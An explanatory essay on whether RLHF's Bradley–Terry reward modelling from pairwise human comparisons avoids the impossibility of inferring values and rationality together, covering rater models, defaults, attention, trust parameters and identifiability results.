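# Does learning from human comparisons in RLHF avoid the impossibility of inferring values and rationality together?

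## What is the impossibility result, and how does RLHF learn from comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. For example, most people can say which of two poems they like more, even though hardly anyone could write a program to grade poems. Developers fit a reward function to many such judgements, so that it scores how good each answer is, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

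Inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do, is older than RLHF. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the two problems as closely related and notes that papers on RLHF rarely mention the older field. They arguably should, because that field includes an impossibility result. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot show what a person values. An observer also needs an assumption about how rational the person is, which more observation cannot supply. RLHF learns from people's choices between answers, which are a form of behaviour. So either something about these choices exempts RLHF from the theorem, or RLHF already makes an assumption of the kind the theorem requires.

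### Planners and reward functions

A man who plays chess with his daughter every Sunday and loses every game may want to win but play badly, or he may want her to win and be skilled at losing on purpose. His moves are consistent with both explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann separate such explanations into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the person values. The planner is the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour, and it includes every bias and mistake. A planner–reward pair is a hypothesis about both, and it is compatible if it reproduces the observed behaviour. The weak player who wants to win and the skilled player who wants to lose are both compatible pairs.

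In the formal version, a person moves through a set of states (positions on the board, say) and takes an action in each. A reward function R gives every combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1. A policy π assigns one action to every state. A planner p takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so the pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy when p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including the moves the person would make in positions that never came up. The observer has nothing more to learn from watching, so any remaining ambiguity is not due to a lack of data.

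Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 has two halves. For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. For any planner p that can produce π, some reward function R satisfies p(R) = π. The first half holds because one possible planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. The second half follows from the definition of "can produce π". Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial.

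The chess player's moves don't rule out any reward function. He may want to win, to lose, or to keep his knights on white squares, and for each of these goals, some planner would lead to the moves he made. His moves do rule out some planners, but that is little help. For example, if he ever opens with a different move, his planner can't be one that always opens with the king's pawn regardless of the reward function.

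Probabilities do not rescue the observer either. To say how likely a policy is under a given reward function, one has to add up its likelihood under each possible planner, weighted by how probable that planner is:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

The sum cannot be computed without the weights P(p), and those weights are the missing assumption about rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without a further premise.

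A policy's regret under a reward function is how much less reward it gets than the best policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. If a machine chooses a policy without knowing the true reward function, there is some reward function under which that policy's regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. This is a worst-case bound, and it doesn't show how likely the worst case is.

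Inverse reinforcement learning also has milder ambiguities that are easy to confuse with this one. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, is harmless because it does not change which outcomes are better than others. Several reward functions can also make the same behaviour optimal in one environment, but an observer can remove this ambiguity by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity between planner and reward function may remain even then, and it matters because the candidates include reward functions that rank outcomes in opposite orders.

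### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Results of this kind are common in learning theory, where they are called No Free Lunch theorems, and the standard remedy is to favour simplicity. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, for example, so scientists choose a simple curve that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann try the same remedy on planner–reward pairs. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object, and use a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to pairs with shorter programs. The remedy fails because some absurd pairs are about as simple as the simplest compatible pair.

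One of these combines the indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the reward function, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this reading, the chess player wants nothing, and his moves don't depend on any goal. Another combines the greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward in every state, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The chess player is then perfectly rational and wanted each blunder when he made it. A third negates both parts of the second, giving a planner that always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward and a reward function that gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. In this case, he dislikes every move he makes and always chooses wrongly.

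The absurd pairs are nearly as simple as a compatible pair can be. A program that writes out p and R needs only one more instruction, "apply p to R", to write out π, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than π. Each absurd pair is π plus a line or two of code, which either tells the planner to ignore its input or gives a reward of 1 for matching π and picks the action with the highest reward. These pairs are therefore all within a small constant of the shortest possible length. Simplicity gives no advantage over them to a pair that a psychologist would recognise, such as a wish to win at chess combined with a realistic set of weaknesses at the game.

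Ruling out these degenerate pairs by hand would not solve the problem, because a reversed version of the true pair also fits the behavior. Let (p, R) be the true pair, and define −p as the planner that flips the sign of the reward function and then proceeds as p would, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair (−p, −R) reproduces every action, and its program adds little more than two sign changes to the original. If the man wants to win but calculates poorly, the reversed hypothesis is that he wants to lose but mistakenly tries to win, and calculates poorly. A machine that adopted this hypothesis would work against his wishes. The reversed pair is arguably worse than the degenerate ones, because it keeps all the detail of the true pair and nothing in its form shows that it is wrong.

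Simplicity depends on the programming language, and one can rig a language so that the true pair has a program one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations above (applying a planner, flipping both signs, building the degenerate pairs) lengthen a program by at most some constant c. They leave how small c must be to intuition. Given such a language, they prove that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible ones, and that every compatible pair has a reversed version of comparable length.

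They also argue informally for Conjecture 9, that a reasonable pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is much more complex than the simplest compatible pairs. They cannot prove it because they cannot define "reasonable" formally, and a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem. They give three reasons for the conjecture. First, specifying a reasonable pair requires putting a number on every bias. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and one person's judgements can change after a little argument, so any particular pair contains choices that the policy does not determine. Third, thinkers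 have looked for a simple recipe for a very long time without agreeing on one, though this is only suggestive.

The impossibility result depends little on the conjecture, though. If the conjecture were false, the reasonable pair would rank about equal to the absurd ones instead of below them, and its reversed version would still exist.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy it returns. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs themselves, but still allows hybrids that use one pair in some states and another in the rest.

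### Normative assumptions

People nonetheless infer one another's wishes constantly, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation. These are assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and so about what is a value and what is a mistake.

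Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win big, and call because she takes his confidence as a sign that he holds the one hand that beats hers. In this situation the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. An onlooker in real life would find out which one Alice has by watching how she plays when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann grant this, but they point out that the onlooker already brings many normative assumptions to the new evidence. They hope that once somebody has stated a small set of such assumptions, the rest could be inferred from data.

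### From a rater's choice to a trained model

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) treats InstructGPT, OpenAI's March 2022 model, as the canonical example of RLHF. Its developers first trained a language model on answers written by people, then fitted a reward model to human comparisons, and finally trained the language model to score highly on the reward model.

In a comparison, the language model writes two answers to a prompt, and a human rater says which is better. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while an early Anthropic project used eight points, which allowed no tie. Lambert recounts that in that project, as in others, the developers reduced the grades to a choice of one answer over the other before they trained the reward model. The choice is relative, so if both answers are wrong, the rater picks the less bad one.

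A pile of choices is not yet a reward function. The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, the backbone of reward modelling according to *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with Lambert's book. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives an equivalent form:

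P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The right-hand side is the logistic function σ of r(A) − r(B), so the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, each option has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If A's score is higher by 1, A has a 73 per cent chance, which rises to 88 per cent for a difference of 2 and 95 per cent for a difference of 3. Equivalently, the log odds of choosing A (the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B) equal the difference in score. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. This is the harmless ambiguity of the added constant mentioned earlier.

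The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Developers adjust its parameters so that the formula gives the highest possible likelihood to the choices that raters actually made. In practice they minimise the average, over all comparisons, of

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

as Lambert derives step by step. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, this loss is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13, and the correction to the parameters is correspondingly larger. Suppose a hundred raters judged the same pair and 73 chose A. A difference in score of about 1 then fits best, so it is the rate of disagreement among the raters that fixes the size of the gap.

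This fitting produces the learned reward. In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, in the classic recipe) makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the one they started with. Raters don't see most of these answers, so the learned reward stands in for their opinion.

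### The planner inside the formula

The Bradley–Terry formula looks like a piece of statistics, but inverse reinforcement learning has the same formula under another name. Much work in that field assumes Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality: people choose better options exponentially more often, but not always. The probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × r), where r is the option's reward and β expresses how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the person almost always takes the best one. With only two options the probabilities have to add up to one, so

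P(A over B) = exp(βr(A)) / [exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B))]

This is the Bradley–Terry model with every score multiplied by β. The usual formula for RLHF omits β because the comparisons cannot determine it. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves each probability unchanged, so a reliable rater with mild preferences and an erratic rater with strong ones can produce the same data.

In RLHF, developers therefore choose a planner beforehand instead of inferring it. They make β positive, which assumes that raters tend to choose the answer they value more, so the data only have to determine the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann consider noisy rationality too strong an assumption, because people make systematic errors, and repeated errors in one direction distort the inference. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry formula a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF. These views are compatible,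 because an assumption that is false about people can still produce a helpful chatbot.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model to the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. It uses the same link, but replaces each answer's score with a multiple of the log ratio of the answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives DPO from the same penalised training objective.

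### What part human comparisons play in 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. According to Lambert and Timbers, there was a single pipeline in 2022, and reinforcement learning on automatically checked rewards became central with DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. In 2026, they write, a growing number of recipes train many specialist models and merge them into one. Automatic checks suit mathematics and coding, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers have turned to rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. An AI judge scores an answer against the criteria, and a program combines the scores into one number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that this kind of training depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

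AI judges now also do much of the comparing. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that AI feedback has become the default. Cost is an obvious reason, since he estimates that a piece of human preference data costs one to ten dollars or more and the AI equivalent less than a cent. Yet he also reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive moat. The mix of human and AI comparisons behind the latest models is not public. When developers fit a reward model to an AI judge's choices between two answers, they usually still use the Bradley–Terry formula, with the judge in place of the human rater.

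## Does the result still hold when people only compare two answers?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved their theorem for a person who acts in an environment, such as a chess player who moves from position to position. The proof carries over with few changes to a rater who says which of two answers is better. The rater doesn't have to plan ahead, which might seem to make their values easier to infer than a chess player's, but the proof doesn't depend on planning.

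In the comparison setting, a state is a prompt with two answers, and an action is the choice of one of them. The reward function gives each answer a number. The policy is a table that lists the probability of each choice for every pair of answers, and the planner is the rule that turns the reward function into that table. The planner is therefore the rater model, and the Bradley–Terry model is one candidate among many. The observer again knows the whole table exactly, which is more than any finite number of labels could provide.

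The original policies are deterministic, whereas a rater who sees the same pair twice may choose differently. Armstrong and Mindermann say in a footnote that they chose their setting for convenience and that it also covers pseudo-random policies. A computer's random numbers follow from a hidden starting number, so a choice based on them is deterministic if that number is part of the state. Letting the planner return probabilities is simpler. The indifferent planner then returns the rater's table for any reward function, so every reward function still belongs to some compatible pair. The reversed pair also remains compatible, because flipping both signs leaves the probabilities unchanged.

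Comparisons can rule out the absurd explanation that a person never makes mistakes. In the original setting, a reward can depend on both the state and the action, so every blunder could be treated as something the chess player wanted. A reward model in RLHF, however, gives an answer the same score whichever answer it is compared with. If a rater mostly picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores makes all three choices correct, so the rater must be making some mistake. This rules out a perfectly rational planner for that rater, but every reward function remains possible.

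### Five explanations for the same choices

Suppose that a rater compares three answers to the same question many times. The rater picks A over B 73 per cent of the time, B over C 73 per cent of the time, and A over C 88 per cent of the time. The log odds are about 1, 1 and 2. One can describe many possible raters by writing the log odds for each pair as

log odds = default + β × (difference in reward)

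A default is a tendency to choose one answer for reasons other than its reward, such as a liking for long answers. β measures reliability, as in Boltzmann rationality, but here it may also be negative or differ from pair to pair. The Bradley–Terry model sets β to 1 and every default to 0. All five raters in this table would make exactly the choices above.

| Rater | Rewards of A, B, C | β for A–B, B–C, A–C | Defaults for A–B, B–C, A–C |
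|---|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the better answer | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Usually picks the worse answer | 0, 1, 2 | −1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Values all three equally | 0, 0, 0 | any | 1, 1, 2 |
| Values B most, but has other leanings | 0, 3, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 4, −2, 2 |
| Values A by far the most, but overlooks much of its advantage | 10, 1, 0 | 1/9, 1, 1/5 | 0, 0, 0 |

The rater who values B most is the least obvious case. B is worth 3 more than A, so reward alone would make the log odds of choosing A over B −3, but a default of 4 towards A raises them to 1. B is also worth 3 more than C, and a default of 2 towards C lowers the log odds of choosing B over C from 3 to 1. A and C are worth the same, so the log odds of choosing A over C are 2, entirely because of the default of 2 towards A.

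A developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model gets the rewards (2, 1, 0) from all five raters, apart from an arbitrary constant. The developer then trains the language model to write more answers like A. This suits the rater who usually picks the better answer and the one who overlooks much of A's advantage. But for the rater who usually picks the worse answer, A is the worst of the answers, and the training makes answers like it the most common.

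### A more realistic family of planners

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies a family of psychologically plausible planners and finds that their choices still do not determine the reward. This is evidence against the objection that the theorem is only so strong because it allows planners that resemble no real person, such as ones that consistently pick the answer they value less, and that more realistic planners might leave less uncertainty about the reward.

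Xing's model, from July 2026, has the same form as the equation above:

log odds = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the difference in deliberative reward, which is the value a rater would assign to an answer after taking in all the relevant information and applying the developer's intended criterion. The default η covers the effects of order, format and prior expectations. The attention multiplier β can vary between pairs but cannot be negative. It is high when the difference is easy to see, as when one answer is incoherent, and low when the difference is hard to find, as when one of two fluent answers contains a subtle error.

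The motivation comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people treat attention as a cost. The rater maximises the expected payoff minus κ times the amount of information that goes into the choice, where κ is the price of a unit of information. Under the best strategy, the log odds of choosing the first answer over the second are

log(p₁ / p₂) + (difference in payoff) / κ

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the rater would choose the first and the second answer on average, over everything that might turn out to be true of them. The logarithm corresponds to the default, and 1/κ corresponds to β, so the rater responds more strongly to a difference when information about it is cheap. This formula holds for a particular set of facts about the answers, and only if the rater might still choose either of them given those facts. It does not give the overall probability of a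 choice in general. Xing therefore describes the model as motivated by the theory, and not derived from it.

The model already contains two normative assumptions. Since β cannot be negative, a rater without defaults never leans towards the less valuable answer. And the developer's intended criterion decides what counts as value and what counts as a default. A liking for long answers is a default if the developer wants concise ones, but it might be part of the reward if the developer wants thorough ones. Even with both assumptions in place, though, Xing's Proposition 3 says that any rewards v, combined with any non-negative multipliers, reproduce the choice probabilities exactly if the defaults are

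η(i, j) = ℓ(i, j) − β(i, j) × (v(i) − v(j))

where ℓ(i, j) is the log odds of choosing answer i over answer j. The proof is a substitution: putting these defaults into the model cancels everything except ℓ. The default makes up for whatever the reward doesn't explain, which is a milder version of the planner that ignores the reward altogether.

Requiring β to be non-negative therefore does not rule out the reversed ranking. Suppose the true rewards for A, B and C are (0, 1, 2) and β = 1 for every pair. The defaults then have to be 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C, and 4 for A over C. An ordinary preference for longer answers could produce them. If A is the longest answer and C the shortest, and length adds 4 points to A, 2 to B and nothing to C, the rater chooses as if the rewards were (4, 3, 2), which differ from (2, 1, 0) only by a constant. The Bradley–Terry model fits these choices perfectly,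 but the learned reward ranks the answers in the reverse of their true order.

Xing's Corollary 1 covers cases where β is the same for every pair and the default for each pair is the difference between two numbers, one for each answer. The fitted reward for an answer then equals β times its deliberative reward plus its default number. The quality of the fit can't reveal a default like this. A rater with such a default is also far more believable than one who picks the worse answer on purpose.

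### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Comparing three answers in pairs gives three log odds, but there are eight unknowns: two differences in reward, three multipliers and three defaults. Comparing a fourth answer with these three gives three more log odds but adds seven more unknowns. So collecting comparisons of new answers widens the gap between the number of unknowns and the number of log odds.

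Collecting more labels for the same pairs doesn't help either, and Xing shows why with Fisher information, which measures how much an observation narrows down an unknown quantity. With several unknowns, it takes the form of a matrix. If the default is known but Δ and β are not, the matrix for one label is

q(1 − q) × [β², βΔ ; βΔ, Δ²]

where q is the probability of the choice and the semicolon separates the two rows. The bottom row is a multiple of the top one (Δ/β times as large), so the matrix has rank one: a label carries information about only one combination of the two unknowns, their product βΔ. Treating the default as unknown too gives a three-by-three matrix, again of rank one. This is because the three quantities affect the choice only through the single number η + βΔ.

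For A against B, with β = 1 and Δ = 1, all four entries of the two-by-two matrix are about 0.2. Ten thousand labels raise every entry to about 2,000, but the rows are still identical. The developer therefore knows precisely that βΔ is 1, but not whether the difference is 1 and the rater is attentive or the difference is 9 and the rater is mostly inattentive. Labels for other pairs would help if all pairs shared the same β and had no defaults, but in Xing's model each pair has its own.

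A larger neural network would not improve the fit, because every row of the table above already fits the data perfectly. Larger networks can represent more complicated reward functions, which is useful when a smaller network fits the data badly.

A prior over rewards doesn't settle the question either. Suppose two developers consider only two hypotheses. In the first, the rewards are (2, 1, 0) and the rater has no defaults. In the second, the rewards are (0, 1, 2) and the rater likes long answers. One developer gives the first hypothesis a probability of 90 per cent and the other gives it 40 per cent. More data would usually bring their opinions closer, but these hypotheses give every possible set of labels the same probability, so after a million labels the developers would still be at 90 and 40 per cent. Even this comparison requires each hypothesis to include a planner, because rewards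 alone don't give the labels a definite probability.

Making the rater model more flexible can introduce new ambiguities. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses reward models that give each answer a mean score and a spread to represent disagreement between raters. The probability of choosing one answer over another then depends on the difference between the means divided by the combined spread, so doubling every mean and every spread leaves the probabilities unchanged. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this ambiguity only because it fixes the amount of noise in advance.

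Fang and colleagues remove the ambiguity by adding two labels to each answer, which record whether it passes a low and a high threshold of quality. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer has an 84 per cent chance of passing the low one and a 50 per cent chance of passing the high one. The mean must then be 1 and the standard deviation about 1, because 84 per cent of a normal distribution lies above the point one standard deviation below its mean. These labels do not come from comparisons, and in the experiments Fang and colleagues produced them with other reward models and AI judges. The labels fix the scale, but they don't remove a bias that they share with the comparisons. If a confident tone makes an answer more likely to win comparisons, it may also make the answer more likely to pass a threshold.

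### What the choices reveal if raters have no defaults

If a developer could rule out all defaults, the choices would reveal a good deal more. Each multiplier would have to equal the log odds divided by the difference in reward:

β(i, j) = ℓ(i, j) / (v(i) − v(j))

Since β cannot be negative, the answer that wins more often must have the higher reward. In the three-answer example, this excludes the rewards (0, 1, 2), which would require a β of −1 for every pair, and (0, 3, 0), which would require a β of −1/3 for A against B. Only reward functions that rank A above B and B above C remain.

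The sizes of the differences remain unknown, however. The rewards (10, 1, 0) fit with multipliers of 1/9, 1 and 1/5, and the rewards (10, 9, 0) fit with multipliers of 1, 1/9 and 1/5. Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so a correct ranking of the answers isn't enough to show which model to prefer. Suppose one language model always writes answers like B, and a second writes answers like A half the time and like C the other half. Under the rewards (2, 1, 0), both average 1. Under (10, 1, 0), the second model is much better, averaging 5 against the first's 1. Under (10, 9, 0), it is much worse, averaging 5 against 9.

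Even the ranking can be undetermined when raters split evenly. Without defaults, a 50–50 split can mean that two answers are equally good, or that β is zero and the raters have missed a difference of any size in either direction. Xing describes such comparisons as hard either because the answers are close or because the difference is hidden. The Bradley–Terry model treats the answers as close in both cases. The hidden cases are probably more worrying, since they include fluent answers with errors that few raters notice.

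Low attention increases the number of labels the developer needs, even when the developer knows β. Suppose one answer is better than the other by exactly 1 point, and the developer wants to identify the better one with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. By Xing's lower bound, this takes at least 4 labels if β is 1 and at least 325 if β is 0.1. If β might be arbitrarily close to zero, no fixed number of labels can guarantee this accuracy.

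Xing also offers some evidence, from an experiment by Tavares and colleagues, that attention and defaults vary in practice. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of the true difference on the log odds, which is β in Xing's model, ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another. For a given difference, each extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it. This looks like a default, although people may also look longer at the bar they are about to choose. The task tests perception, so the numbers may not carry over to judgements about text. Xing could measure β here only because the experimenters had set the angles and so knew the true difference, and nobody has an equivalent number for two essays.

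### Raters who may be reliable or contrary

Comparing several raters can narrow the possibilities. If one rater's log odds for a pair are 1 and another's are 2, and both place the same value on each answer, then the second rater is twice as reliable, whatever the difference in reward. In *Relatively Rational*, Yamagata et al. use this kind of reasoning to estimate the ratios between raters' reliability from their choices alone, assuming that the raters share the same values and are Boltzmann-rational. But if one rater's log odds are 1 and another's are −1, the ratio shows only that one of them tends to pick the worse answer, not which one.

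Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, study this situation. Their method, which dates from January 2026, learns one reward function R for all raters and a trust parameter α for each. It compares trajectories, which are recordings of what a simulated robot did, and the probability that a rater prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

σ(α × (R(A) − R(B)))

where σ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If a rater's trust is positive, the method takes the rater's choices at face value. If it is near zero, it largely ignores them, and if it is negative, it reverses them. A consistently contrary rater is then a useful source of information.

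The formula depends only on the product of trust and the difference in reward, so flipping the signs of both the reward function and every rater's trust leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues prove that if the comparisons connect all the trajectories and the raters overlap on enough pairs, the choices determine the reward function up to a constant and an overall sign once the size of the largest trust value is fixed. Assuming a single trust value per rater and no defaults therefore excludes almost all the alternatives, but not Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair.

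In practice, the training procedure selects one of the two rankings. Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in every rater and zero reward for every trajectory. The first update then works like an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, so the majority of raters determines which ranking it favors. Trust rises for raters who agree with that ranking and falls for those who don't, which reinforces it. If the reward function starts with large random values instead, the ranking may follow those values before the raters have much influence.

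To test this, Hosseini and colleagues simulated groups of four raters and ran the training 200 times for each group. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction.

| Group of raters | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 contrary | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 contrary | 0% | 62.5% |

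Another experiment covered every mixture of reliable, random and contrary raters in a group of ten. When the rewards started at zero, the method found the correct ranking about 99 per cent of the time if reliable raters outnumbered contrary ones. It did about as well as chance when the numbers were equal, and found the reversed ranking when contrary raters outnumbered reliable ones.

The method is useful when its assumption that most raters are reliable holds. On a simulated task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a target, with one contrary rater among four, it succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, while a standard method that trusts all raters equally stayed near zero. No two raters judged the same pair in these experiments, so the theorem does not strictly apply. But the reliability of most raters cannot be inferred from their choices. It is a normative assumption that the developer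 has to supply.

The assumption that most raters prefer better answers is plausible in general, since it would be very strange if most preferred worse answers on every subject, but it is less safe for particular kinds of question. This method gives each rater only one trust value, and Hosseini and colleagues leave trust that varies with the situation to future work. If raters judge most questions well but share a preference for confident wrong answers on the hard ones, the method would still give them all high trust, and the learned reward would include their error.

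## What does assuming the Bradley–Terry model settle?

A developer who assumes the Bradley–Terry model can work out the rewards by subtraction. In the three-answer example, the log odds were 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. If C's reward is 0, B's must be 1 and A's must be 2, and the only other solutions add the same constant to all three. The developer could skip comparing A with C, since the model requires the log odds for that pair to be the sum of the other two.

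This works for any number of answers, provided that a chain of comparisons links each answer to every other. Unlimited data would then leave only one possible value for each difference in reward, a property called identification. Each new answer adds one unknown, however many pairs it appears in, whereas in Xing's model every new pair had its own default and multiplier.

If no chain of comparisons links two groups of answers, the gap between the groups stays unknown. In RLHF, the two answers in a comparison usually respond to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own free constant. This doesn't harm training, because the constant doesn't change which answers to that prompt score higher. But it means a poem that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than a recipe that scores 2.

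The model also sets the unit of reward by fixing β at 1. If the raters' β is 0.5, the learned rewards are half the size of the true ones. The ranking of answers and any ranking of language models by average reward are still correct. But the scale matters when the developer weighs the reward against the penalty for drifting from the starting model, since halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

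### Which clause removes which explanation

The rival raters in the last section all make the same choices, so only an assumption can rule them out. The Bradley–Terry model rules them out with three assumptions.

| Clause | Raters it excludes | What the choices leave open without it |
|---|---|---|
| β is positive | The one who usually picks the worse answer | Whether to reverse all the rewards |
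| There are no defaults | The one who values all answers equally, the one who values B most, and anyone who leans towards long answers | Everything, since any rewards fit |
| β is the same for every pair | The one who overlooks much of A's advantage | The sizes of the differences, though not the ranking |

The clause against defaults does the most work, since a positive β alone leaves even the reversed ranking possible.

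The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that a logistic curve relates the difference in reward between two options to the probability that a rater chooses one over the other. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares this curve with the normal distribution used in Thurstone's 1927 model. The two models are hard to tell apart. If raters choose A over B and B over C 73 per cent of the time each, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they will choose A over C 88 per cent of the time, and Thurstone's predicts 89 per cent. The choice of curve affects the sizes of the differences in reward but not the ranking of the options.

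### What links the answers in practice

Real comparisons in RLHF rarely form chains. Sun and colleagues point out that developers typically compare each answer only once, so N answers yield N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each of N competitors from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A public arena that ranks chatbots easily meets this requirement, with 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models.

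A reward model makes up for the missing links because it is a neural network that computes scores from the content of the answers, so a comparison involving one answer also affects the scores of similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that such a network can learn the choice probabilities as the data grow, as long as the true reward function is smooth enough. This adds an assumption about similarity to the assumption about raters. The added assumption is more ordinary, because a developer can check the predictions on new comparisons.

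Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measured how well existing datasets provide these links. They fitted a reward model to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested all four models on comparisons from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. The right answers came from another reward model, so accuracy here means agreement with that model. Two of the datasets concentrate on safety and had little connection to the test answers, with connectivity of 3.3 and 0.85. Their models were 74 and 75 per cent accurate. SHP had a connectivity of 15.1, and its model reached 78 per cent. UltraFeedback's model reached 82 per cent with a connectivity of only 9.0, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to larger gaps between UltraFeedback's scores.

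### Rewards over sequences of actions

When an AI system acts in many steps, as a robot does, a rater may compare whole trajectories. The rater model then applies to the total reward of each trajectory, so the comparisons don't fully determine the reward for each step.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much freedom remains if raters are Boltzmann-rational with a known β and the data are unlimited. When raters compare complete trajectories, the developer cannot detect a change called potential shaping, which adds

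γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ is a function that gives each state a number, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Whatever one step adds for arriving in a state, the next step subtracts for leaving it. Over the whole trajectory only −Φ of the starting state remains, so if all starting states have the same Φ, every total shifts by the same amount. A robot might get a bonus for picking up a cup, for example, and pay it back while holding the cup and putting it down. This ambiguity is harmless, because it doesn't change which behaviour is best.

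Steps that cannot occur in the training environment are more of a problem. The comparisons never involve them, so they don't constrain the rewards for those steps. If the developer moves the robot to a place where these steps are possible, its behaviour there depends on how the learning algorithm happens to extrapolate.

If raters can also compare fragments of any length, including a single step against no step, only the rewards of impossible steps remain undetermined. These comparisons fix the constant that could otherwise be added to every step's reward, because an empty fragment has a total reward of 0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this kind of training to modern neural networks, using clips of one to two seconds. When two clips are equally long, a constant added to every step cancels out, and Christiano and colleagues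 shifted the rewards to average zero.

Skalse and colleagues also find that raters who make mistakes can reveal more than raters who never do. Perfect raters reveal only which trajectory is better, while how often Boltzmann-rational raters err also shows how much better it is. This works only because the developer knows exactly how the errors depend on the rewards. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results rely heavily on the precise form of the noise, and they leave other kinds of raters to future work.

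### What supports the model

Luce's choice axiom (1959) requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. If people choose tea twice as often as coffee, adding juice to the menu should leave that ratio at two to one. When the axiom holds, each option can be given a positive number so that people choose in proportion to these numbers, and the logarithm of an option's number is its Bradley–Terry score. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) consider the resulting rule a reasonable hypothesis about raters, but they call the correct assumption "essentially an empirical question". That question is about how people choose, and a rater who chooses purely by length could satisfy the axiom perfectly, in which case the scores would measure length.

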